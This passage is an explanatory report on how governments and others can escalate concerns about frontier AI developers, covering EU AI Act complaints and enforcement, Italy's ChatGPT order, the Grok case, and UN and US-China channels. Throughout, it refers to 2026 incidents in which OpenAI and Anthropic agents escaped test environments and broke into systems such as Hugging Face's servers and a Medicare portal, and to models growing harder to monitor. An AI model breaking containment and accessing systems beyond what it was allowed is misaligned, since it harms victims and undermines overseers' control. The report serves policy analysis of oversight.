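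Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain under Article 85 (Eduverse, *Remedies and penalties*). However, the AI Office's complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of model providers in Articles 53 to 55 (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Those duties include risk assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, the subjects of most concerns about frontier AI. In the invented Corvane case, a patient in Porto could not complain that Corvane had failed to assess the model's risks, though she could complain about the product that copied her file if Corvane had made the product as well as the model.

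Complainants must identify themselves. They get a reference number, and the AI Office tells them if the matter is outside its remit. The office can also pass the complaint to a national authority if the complainant agrees, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*.

Companies that build on another company's model can complain about breaches of the duties in Articles 53 to 55. They have to show that they qualify, give reasons and attach evidence where they can. Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint could give the AI Office enough facts to open an inquiry. But an attack by a model does not in itself entitle a victim such as Hugging Face to complain this way, and a model still in testing usually has no outside companies building on it.

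Employees often know better than victims what went wrong, because the evidence is in the developer's records. The whistleblower tool lets them report anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. EU law also protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, but this protection works through member states' national laws. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but if her employer fired her for it, she would probably have to rely on American law.

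A national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when the authority's work requires it. It can also request help from the scientific panel. The AI Office has two weeks to answer that request and must give reasons if it refuses.

### The scientific panel's alert

A qualified alert is the only route that makes the AI Office decide by a deadline whether to use its powers. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the scientific panel can send one if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert on the second ground could lead the Commission to formally designate the model, which would bring duties to assess risks and report incidents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

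*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel sends alerts to the AI Office. With 60 members on the panel, an alert needs at least 31 votes. The panel can issue an alert on its own initiative and must give reasons. The AI Office can first ask for more information. Once it considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert.

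The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer if a third of its members, or 20 people, support doing so. If the AI Office refuses, it must explain why. The regulation does not require an explanation when the office closes an alert, although an alert needs more votes and is likely to concern something more serious. Requiring a written explanation in both cases would be a simple improvement.

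The panel is not known to have issued any alert by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes members supplying questions for the AI Office and planning future work at the 23 November meeting, and mentions no alert. The panel could still have issued one without publishing it, because the rules on what it must publish do not specifically mention alerts.

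In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts to monitor models during the year before its full powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert during the first ten months of that year.

Member states had also limited whom the Commission could choose for the scientific panel. They had secured quotas that give each country at least one expert if a suitable candidate applies. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, objected to these quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would have enough people who understood the most advanced models, and he wanted specialists who test such models independently.

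The members include some of those specialists, such as Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the testing organisation Apollo Research. Yoshua Bengio is also a member, and co-chairs the UN's panel. The European Commission describes most members as academics. Governments may be more willing to accept warnings from a panel with members from every country, but gathering 31 votes from people with very different specialities could take too long in a fast-moving incident.

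### From questions to fines

Once a concern has reached the AI Office, the Commission has four main powers over the provider of a general-purpose model:

1. **Request information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first, as *Article 91* provides. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
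2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** The AI Office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts, including panel members. It may do so if the company's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. **Request measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An order to reduce a systemic risk must rest on serious concerns that an evaluation has substantiated. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and end the case.
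4. **Fine the company (Article 101).** The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine.

The Commission can fine a company without evaluating its model if the company ignores a request or gives misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

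Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted by Help Net Security, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks having to stop using a system until someone can prove it complies would hurt more than a single payment.

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office can hire outside experts and gets help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, but a full evaluation of a frontier model would still take up a large share of its specialists.

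### How the Commission handled the 2026 incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the summer's hacking incidents by 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began, according to The Indian Express. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq, one group of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, and was mainly about copyright. Press reports sometimes merge the two groups, wrongly implying that the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about dangerous models.

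The Commission did not name the companies at first, cash.ch reported. On 9 October its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, met the scientific panel to discuss loss of control over models, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI systems that improve themselves. Five days later, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, relayed this under a headline saying the EU "investigates" the companies, but the article described a request for information. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had found those documents insufficient. Such a request is legally only a preliminary step and does not imply that the Commission has found a breach.

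On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether they had any effects in Europe, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The panel had contributed some of the questions. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

According to ECO, Virkkunen said that the companies had answered the first requests and that the AI Office was analysing their replies. By her account, the August questions were about general safeguards, so the Commission took 14 weeks after the July briefings to ask formal questions about the incidents. There may have been some informal contact in the meantime, but 14 weeks is slow for a body whose own code gives companies only days to report.

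Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. Pour Demain and the two organisers of the Red Lines campaign, The Future Society and CeSIA, asked EU leaders, in an open letter summarised by Uuk, to support every available step, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

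The AI Office appears to be preparing for evaluations. In late November it invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. If the Commission opens the formal proceedings mentioned in Bloomberg's December report, they will be the first under these powers. The Commission has reason to build its case carefully, because losing in court over the testing exemption could limit what it can do about later incidents.

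### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The dispute is over the extent of the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release. The Act's scope provision, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models" in the EU, wherever the companies are based. Lawyers who think the incidents fall outside the Act can argue that OpenAI's agents were part of a test and that nobody had bought the service they were running on. They have some support from a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the law), under which the duties on models should not apply to purely internal use that is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

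The Commission official who said that the rules apply once an escaped model affects the EU market would have to explain why the exemption doesn't cover such a model. One possible reason is that the exemption excludes "testing in real-world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were outside the test environment. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to collect reliable data. An agent that breaks out of a closed test fits that definition poorly, because its developer never meant to test it there.

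The recital gives the Commission a better argument. An agent that gets into systems holding personal data may affect people's rights, so its use is no longer purely internal. The Act also places some duties on developers before release, such as notifying the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the computing threshold for systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, and the Act's recitals expect companies to evaluate models with systemic risk before selling them. Still, a duty to assess a model before release is different from a duty to report everything that happens during a test, and recitals cannot override the Act's articles.

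The answer to the dispute may also depend on the model. Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into organisations during tests. If one of them was already on sale in Europe, the exemption for testing before release would not cover that test, and the Commission would have a clearer case than it would over an unreleased model.

Neither company can safely rely on the exemption to ignore the Commission's questions. Both sell other models in the EU, and a failure to contain an agent during a test is relevant to whether they manage the risks of those models properly. The Commission can therefore collect evidence before the dispute over the exemption is settled, and would need to win that dispute only to punish the escape itself. The exemption also does not affect other laws, so a prosecutor could treat the break-in as hacking, and a data protection authority could investigate any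 exposure of personal data.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Before the AI Act, European authorities escalated concerns about AI under other laws. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details that month. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training on personal data, did not tell people how it used their information and had no way to check users' ages.

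OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante then set out what the company had to do, including letting people object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI made enough changes for the service to return on 28 April, about a month after the Garante's order.

Spain's authority asked for a discussion at the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. On 13 April the board set up a task force to share information about possible action against OpenAI. It needed one because OpenAI had no European office at the time, which meant that every national authority could open its own case and none was in charge. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office normally leads on cross-border cases, and the board can settle disagreements with a binding decision.

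The task force could coordinate these cases but not decide them. It wrote a common questionnaire for national authorities and published preliminary views in May 2024, including that OpenAI could not avoid the GDPR's accuracy requirement by arguing that accuracy was technically impossible. By then the company had established itself in Ireland, which made the Irish authority the lead authority for new cases. The Garante closed its own case in December 2024 by fining OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

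The concern reached the regional level because several authorities had the same problem and wanted to avoid contradictory answers. The board only coordinated their work because its stronger powers required a lead authority, and there was none. Italy could get results without the board because it could order OpenAI to stop handling Italians' data, and the company wanted to keep its Italian users. A government with a law that applies to the developer may therefore do better to use its own powers first and escalate the case for consistency.

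### Grok's sexualised images

The Grok case was escalated faster and reached a body with more power. Users of the social network X made the images with Grok, xAI's chatbot, in late December 2025 and early January 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Two days later, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

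On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok. On 26 January it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law requires the largest platforms to assess risks before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission wanted to know whether X had done this for Grok. In February Ireland's data protection authority opened its own inquiry into X's use of personal data.

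The Commission already had authority to act, because the Digital Services Act made it responsible for supervising the systemic risks of very large platforms, including X. It also had staff who knew the company, because it had been investigating X since 2023 and had fined it €120 million in December 2025 over other breaches. Opening proceedings also removed the same alleged breaches from the remit of Ireland's platform regulator, which would otherwise have supervised X because the company's European base is in Ireland.

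The evidence was easier to get than in the 2026 hacking cases. Users had posted many of the images publicly, so regulators could see the harm without asking for logs. In the hacking cases, OpenAI and Anthropic held most of the evidence about their agents, and no platform law covered what those agents did during tests.

The national blocks and Ofcom's investigation probably did more than the EU to bring about X's early restrictions, because X announced them 12 days before the Commission opened proceedings. The EU conducted a longer investigation and, after the scandal, changed the law to ban AI systems that make such images. On 2 December, the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping "nudification" apps off their services, The Brussels Times reported. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, while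 the AI Office and national authorities will enforce the ban.

The Grok case also shows a limit of the platform law. The law's systemic-risk duties covered Grok because X had built the chatbot into a very large social network. A small company offering the same image generator on its own website would not have had those duties. The new ban covers such a company, but only for one type of harm, so it would not apply to concerns about hacking or weapons.

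### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The treaty requires its parties to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The first signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States under President Biden. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. It had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

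Once it is in force, the parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties. The conference can:

- recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty
- consider amendments
- help parties settle disputes amicably
- exchange information and hold public hearings.

Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and regularly after that. The conference can't demand records from a developer, hear complaints from individuals or impose penalties. A government could use it to raise a concern about a model with other governments, but the result would be a discussion or, at most, a recommendation.

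The convention handles testing better than the AI Act. Like the Act, it exempts research on AI systems that are not yet available, but not when tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that escapes a test and reaches patient records would fit that wording much more easily than the Act's definition of real-world testing. However, the convention leaves out matters of national security, and it lets each party address risks from private companies through measures other than the convention's own obligations, so long as those measures serve its purpose.

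People in the Council of Europe's member states can also turn to the European Court of Human Rights. If a state failed to protect someone's privacy from an AI system, that person could sue the state after trying the national courts. The court's judgments bind governments but not developers, and cases often take years, so the court would be more useful for correcting a weak national law than for responding to an incident.

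### ASEAN and the African Union

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024 and expanded it in 2025 to cover generative AI. The guide advises companies and governments on matters such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, but it is voluntary. ASEAN has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office, and its members decide by consensus and avoid interfering in one another's affairs.

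Indonesia and Malaysia, both ASEAN members, blocked Grok under their own laws. An ASEAN decision would have taken longer and needed the agreement of every other member. They acted within a day of each other, which may have put more pressure on X than either block would have alone. Since 2025, ASEAN's leaders have supported a regional AI safety network, which could help governments share technical advice and incident reports. The network would give smaller members access to expertise they lack, but it would not give them access to a developer's records.

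The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, is mostly about Africa's development. It encourages governments to invest in skills, data and computing power, and to adopt national rules that protect people from harm. It contains no procedure for complaints about AI developers, and the African Union has no body that could fine them.

The African Union also has a binding treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, the Malabo Convention, which came into force in 2023. It requires ratifying countries to set up data protection authorities and make hacking a crime, so it could support a national case after a breach like the one in Australia. Many of the union's 55 members have not ratified it, and it leaves enforcement to national authorities. If an OpenAI agent broke into a ministry's servers in Ghana, which has ratified the treaty, Ghana could investigate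 under its own law and ask other governments for help. The African Union could coordinate that help but could not require OpenAI to answer Ghana's questions.

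## From governments to the United Nations and to talks between the United States and China

Most countries have no regional body that can question a frontier developer, so a government that wants to do more than apply its own laws usually has to turn to the United Nations. Every state can speak there, but the United States and China can each block a binding decision. The two countries also discuss AI incidents directly, in talks no other government can join.

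### Getting a concern to the Security Council

Under Article 35 of the UN Charter, any member state can write to the Security Council about a situation that might endanger peace, even if it has no seat there. The Council does not have to meet in response. In practice, one of the Council's fifteen members has to ask for a meeting, and the member holding the presidency that month schedules it.

Security Council presidents also choose a few subjects themselves. Security Council Report described a briefing on AI as the planned "signature event" of South Korea's presidency in September 2025, and France used its presidency a year later to raise frontier AI. Australia had no seat on the Council in 2026, so it would have needed a member such as France to raise the Medicare breach there.

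Members can also hold informal "Arria-formula" meetings, which do not require the Council to agree on an agenda. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one on AI and hate speech in December 2023. These meetings are an easy way to present evidence and witnesses, but the Council cannot adopt anything at them.

Article 99 lets the secretary-general, on his own initiative, bring the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten peace. António Guterres used it over Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed the draft resolution that followed. He is not known to have used it for AI, although the Center on International Cooperation reports that in September 2026 he named runaway AI as one of three "existential threats". He steps down at the end of December, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the Role of the UN Secretary-General?*,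 and his successor will then decide whether to use Article 99 for AI.

### Where the veto applies

The five permanent members can veto most of what the Council does, but they cannot use the veto to prevent a discussion.

| Council action | Votes needed | Can one permanent member block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a meeting, set the agenda, invite speakers | 9 of 15 | No |
| Issue a presidential statement | Agreement of all 15 | Yes, and so can any other member |
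| Open a formal investigation | 9 of 15 | Yes |
| Recommend how to settle a dispute | 9 of 15 | Yes, though a party to the dispute is supposed to abstain |
| Order sanctions or other measures | 9 of 15 | Yes |

In 1945 the great powers insisted on a veto over Security Council investigations because they thought an inquiry could start a chain of events that ended in enforcement. As a result, either the United States or China can stop the Council from investigating a concern about frontier AI (step three of the outcome scale), though neither can keep the concern from being discussed (step two). The secretary-general can gather facts on his own authority, but no company has to answer him.

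Casting a veto now has a small political downside. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to debate every veto within ten working days, so the country that cast it can expect to defend it in front of all 193 members.

### What the Council can order

The Security Council's binding powers come mainly from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council must first decide that there is a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order economic sanctions and other peaceful measures, or authorise force.

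The Charter does not define a threat to peace, so the Council is largely free to decide what counts as one. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa did. The Center on International Cooperation reports that France argued in September that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise more accessible, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* gave another reason, that algorithms interacting with each other might one day trigger a war.

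UN members, but not companies, have agreed in Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council can put a company on a sanctions list, but governments have to freeze the company's money. If the Council ordered a limit on AI training and the United States ignored it, the United States, not OpenAI, would be in breach of the Charter.

### Resolution 1540 as a model

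The Council has found a way to influence private conduct, which is to order governments to regulate it. It did this after the attacks of 11 September 2001 with Resolution 1373, which required states to act against the financing of terrorism and, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) recalls, built the Council's counter-terrorism machinery. In April 2004 it applied the method to weapons of mass destruction. Resolution 1540, which all fifteen members supported, requires every state to do several things:

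- ban private individuals and groups from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from helping others to do so
- keep account of sensitive materials and protect them
- control exports and police borders
- report on its progress to a committee of the Council.

The committee reads the reports and matches states that need help with states that offer it. It cannot impose penalties itself. More than 180 states have filed at least one report, but their laws vary widely in quality.

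A similar resolution on frontier AI could require each government to make its developers protect model weights, report serious incidents within 72 hours and warn affected countries. An American law would then have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If Congress had not passed such a law, Australia could have complained to a UN committee.

Resolution 1540 is a weaker precedent than it looks because it demanded very little of the states that drafted it. The permanent members already had nuclear weapons and controlled their own materials, and they wanted to keep both from everyone else. A resolution on frontier AI would restrict American and Chinese companies most. India and other countries also objected in 2004 that fifteen governments were writing law for the whole world, and an AI resolution would revive that complaint.

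Biological weapons are the most promising subject for such a resolution. Resolution 1540 already requires states to ban private assistance with them, which would cover a company that knowingly sold a model to people planning an attack. It has no specific provision for a model that gives expert help its developer did not intend. A resolution filling that gap would be shorter than a general treaty, and the permanent members have no obvious interest in leaving the gap open.

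### The meeting of 23 September 2026

French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired the meeting. The Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face.

All four wanted governments to learn more about incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman wanted fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure about new vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, went furthest, suggesting that companies should have to share full agent traces, the complete records of what an agent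 did. Australia lacked these records after the Medicare breach.

They agreed less about how to control the technology. Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI and rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, quotes him as saying: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei preferred to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify one another's commitments.

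Delangue was more worried about a few companies and countries holding powerful AI while everyone else goes without. He wanted wider use of open-source tools and criticised science-fiction imagery that frightens the public. Safeguards that stop attackers from using a model can also stop victims from using it to defend themselves. Delangue's strongest evidence against tight controls, reported by The Indian Express, was that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted.

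People have good reason to be suspicious when companies ask for rules that they could help to write. Bengio acknowledged that many people think the warnings are a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had validated the evidence. That validation addresses whether the incidents happened, but not whether the companies' preferred remedies are the right ones. In the published accounts, none of the four asked the Council to use its power to bind states.

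British foreign secretary Ed Miliband told the meeting that governments must be able to see what AI companies are doing, and that the UK was working towards a single set of global principles and standards (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The American and Chinese representatives took opposite sides on global regulation, and the Council adopted no text.

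### What the UN has done since

The Council returned to the subject on 24 November in an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua reported that Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks. He also said that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. Much of his speech was about AI in targeting, disinformation and nuclear command rather than frontier developers.

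The Council is not known to have adopted any text on frontier AI by early December. Groups of members can make their own statements, as Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece did on 31 December 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, but that statement represents only those four. Even in a presidential statement on terrorism, prepared for the anniversary of the 2001 attacks, the wording on new technology led to tense talks, according to Global Issues.

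The General Assembly has come closer to a decision, though on a different question. On 25 November its Second Committee, which handles economic and development matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, counts 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* gives 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) reported that China, India and Brazil were among those in favour and that the United States and the European Union objected.

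The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, asks for respect for human rights and calls for wider access to the technology. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) says the draft also warns against letting a few companies and states monopolise AI. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December. Even if it passes, it will only be a recommendation, and its reported contents would do little to help a government find out why an agent entered its servers.

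### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance with a single resolution in August 2025. The Panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. In February 2026 the Assembly approved their appointment by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The Panel writes an annual report on the evidence about AI and can publish shorter briefs. Under its mandate, it does not cover military uses or prescribe policy. It has no complaints procedure, so a government, victim or employee can send it evidence but cannot require it to respond.

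The Panel's brief on AI agents and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) is the best example of how quickly the Panel can bring a technical account of one company's failure to the highest political level of the UN. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the brief appeared just as the Assembly opened in September and gave details of the Hugging Face breach. Within weeks, Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, presented the danger to foreign ministers in the Security Council.

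The Panel still depends on others to investigate because it cannot demand a developer's logs or send its members into a laboratory. OpenAI had already let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face breach and publish their findings, but if a developer discloses nothing, the Panel may have no evidence to assess.

The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, whose co-chairs publish a non-binding summary. Ghana could describe a break-in at one of its ministries and learn that several other countries had experienced the same thing, which would help them spot a pattern. But the meeting takes place only once a year, and a country can't report a breach it doesn't know about. Australia could not have raised its June 2026 breach in Geneva that July because it did not know about the breach at the time.

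The Dialogue is most valuable to countries that other forums leave out. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives.

### The American case against global regulation

The United States has held much the same position for over a year. In September 2025 White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that his government would "totally reject" centralised control by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He gave reasons in a September 2026 speech, and each deserves a separate answer.

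#### Governments do not understand the technology well enough

Kratsios said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." His objection is reasonable for detailed technical limits, such as a computing threshold that would be hard to update once it was in a treaty.

The argument is much weaker against a duty to report incidents. Officials do not need to know how a neural network works to require a company to report that one of its agents broke into a hospital, and such reports would help them understand the technology. The United States also voted against appointing the Panel whose job is to improve that understanding.

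#### Countries should build their own capacity first

Kratsios told other governments that American representatives would legislate for Americans and that "you should do the same for your people", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He pointed to work his government had already done, such as testing new models with companies and setting up clearinghouses for software vulnerabilities.

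A major advantage of national laws is that voters can replace the people who write them. A government without trained staff would also struggle to use information from an international body. But Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier AI, and the White House has tried to stop states from passing their own. As the Medicare breach showed, domestic capacity also does not give a country access to a foreign developer's records.

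Countries can act nationally and internationally at the same time. The International Health Regulations, for example, require governments both to build their own capacity to detect outbreaks and to notify the World Health Organization.

#### Others could gain control

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that international efforts often promote "burdensome regulations" and are increasingly open to Chinese influence. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the administration prefers instead to spread American standards by exporting American technology.

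The November vote showed that a Russian text co-sponsored by North Korea can pass even when the United States and the EU both oppose it. A regulator run by the same majority could give governments that want to slow American companies down a legal way to do it, which is the strongest part of the case against creating one. Enforcement might also be uneven, because journalists, courts and departing employees make violations harder to hide in the United States than in China.

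However, an international body does not have to decide by simple majority. The United States has a veto in the Security Council, and the IAEA reserves places on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Other countries also fear American control. Yeni Şafak's *US rejects globalist AI controls at UN Security Council* reported that Altman and Amodei both told the Council no single nation should dominate AI.

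The United States is ahead in AI and wants to stay there, and this underlies all three arguments. The leading country would lose the most from a worldwide limit on development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that keeping American laboratories at the frontier is the best defence against attacks that use Chinese models (quoted in Frudd (2026), *Bessent*). A government that believes this would oppose such a limit even if it thought the UN was competent and fair. It could still accept a reporting duty, which would not slow its companies down.

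### China's support for UN rules

China wants the UN to be the centre of AI governance. According to CNews, its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in September that governments should give development and security equal importance, and accused certain major powers of trying to keep their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Mills reports that a Chinese plan from October 2026, the Xiong'an Vision, supports UN-centred rules and more open-source cooperation for developing countries.

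Many governments have their own reasons to like this programme. They want access to models and chips, and they have little influence in groups such as the G7. But there are reasons to doubt that China would accept much control over its own developers:

- UN talks give China a sympathetic majority and, so far, no binding duties.
- A global investigator would need Beijing's permission to get data stored in China.
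- "Development" in China's speeches includes access to technology that the United States restricts, and China could treat safety as something to trade for it.

China's offer can still have value even though its motives are mixed. China has hosted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it can accept foreign inspectors in its factories when a treaty applies to everyone. Other governments could test its position on AI by asking it to report an incident in China or let foreign experts examine an unreleased Chinese model. As long as the United States rejects any global scheme, China gets credit for supporting one without having to say what it would allow.

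### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met, but that the summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement.

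The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The administration prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It claimed that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported.

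On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that the two sides would share testing methods in Shenzhen and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

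#### Whether the November exchange took place

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

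VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement contains Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans in control of military AI. Neither side has explained how it would check compliance or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise is wider than the one Xi and President Biden made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it would do nothing about an agent that escapes from a company's test.

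The two governments are not known to have held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November or to have put the incident channel into operation. Their defence officials met on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, but that group is separate and deals with military relations in general, as UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* describes. The presidents' conversation may have been the governments' only exchange on AI that month.

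#### What the channel would need

The United States and China can alert each other only to AI incidents they know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to require major companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

The United States has no such federal law. If one of OpenAI's agents got into a Chinese power company's network, OpenAI might have to report it to California. California could pass the report to the federal government, which could then warn China, but neither step would be required. China's own reporting rules might not cover a developer whose agent attacked someone else's network.

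Experts disagree about the threshold. Triolo expects it to cover an agent that gains unauthorised access to a website in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have covered something like that breach, but Chan's probably would not have. Triolo's lower threshold would produce more alerts but also give officials practice before a real emergency.

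The channel would need some protection from political disputes. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the two countries did not agree to restore contact until November 2023. An AI channel that closed during a dispute would be unavailable when each side had most reason to suspect the other of a deliberate attack. The governments could reduce that risk by having technical staff who speak regularly run the channel, and by promising in writing to keep it open during disputes.

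Even a reliable channel would only carry notifications, so the Chinese government would still have no right to see a developer's logs. Other countries could benefit if the two governments shared their warnings with them, but neither has promised to.

### The G7, the G20 and the national institutes

Between a single government and the UN there are smaller groups that can move faster.

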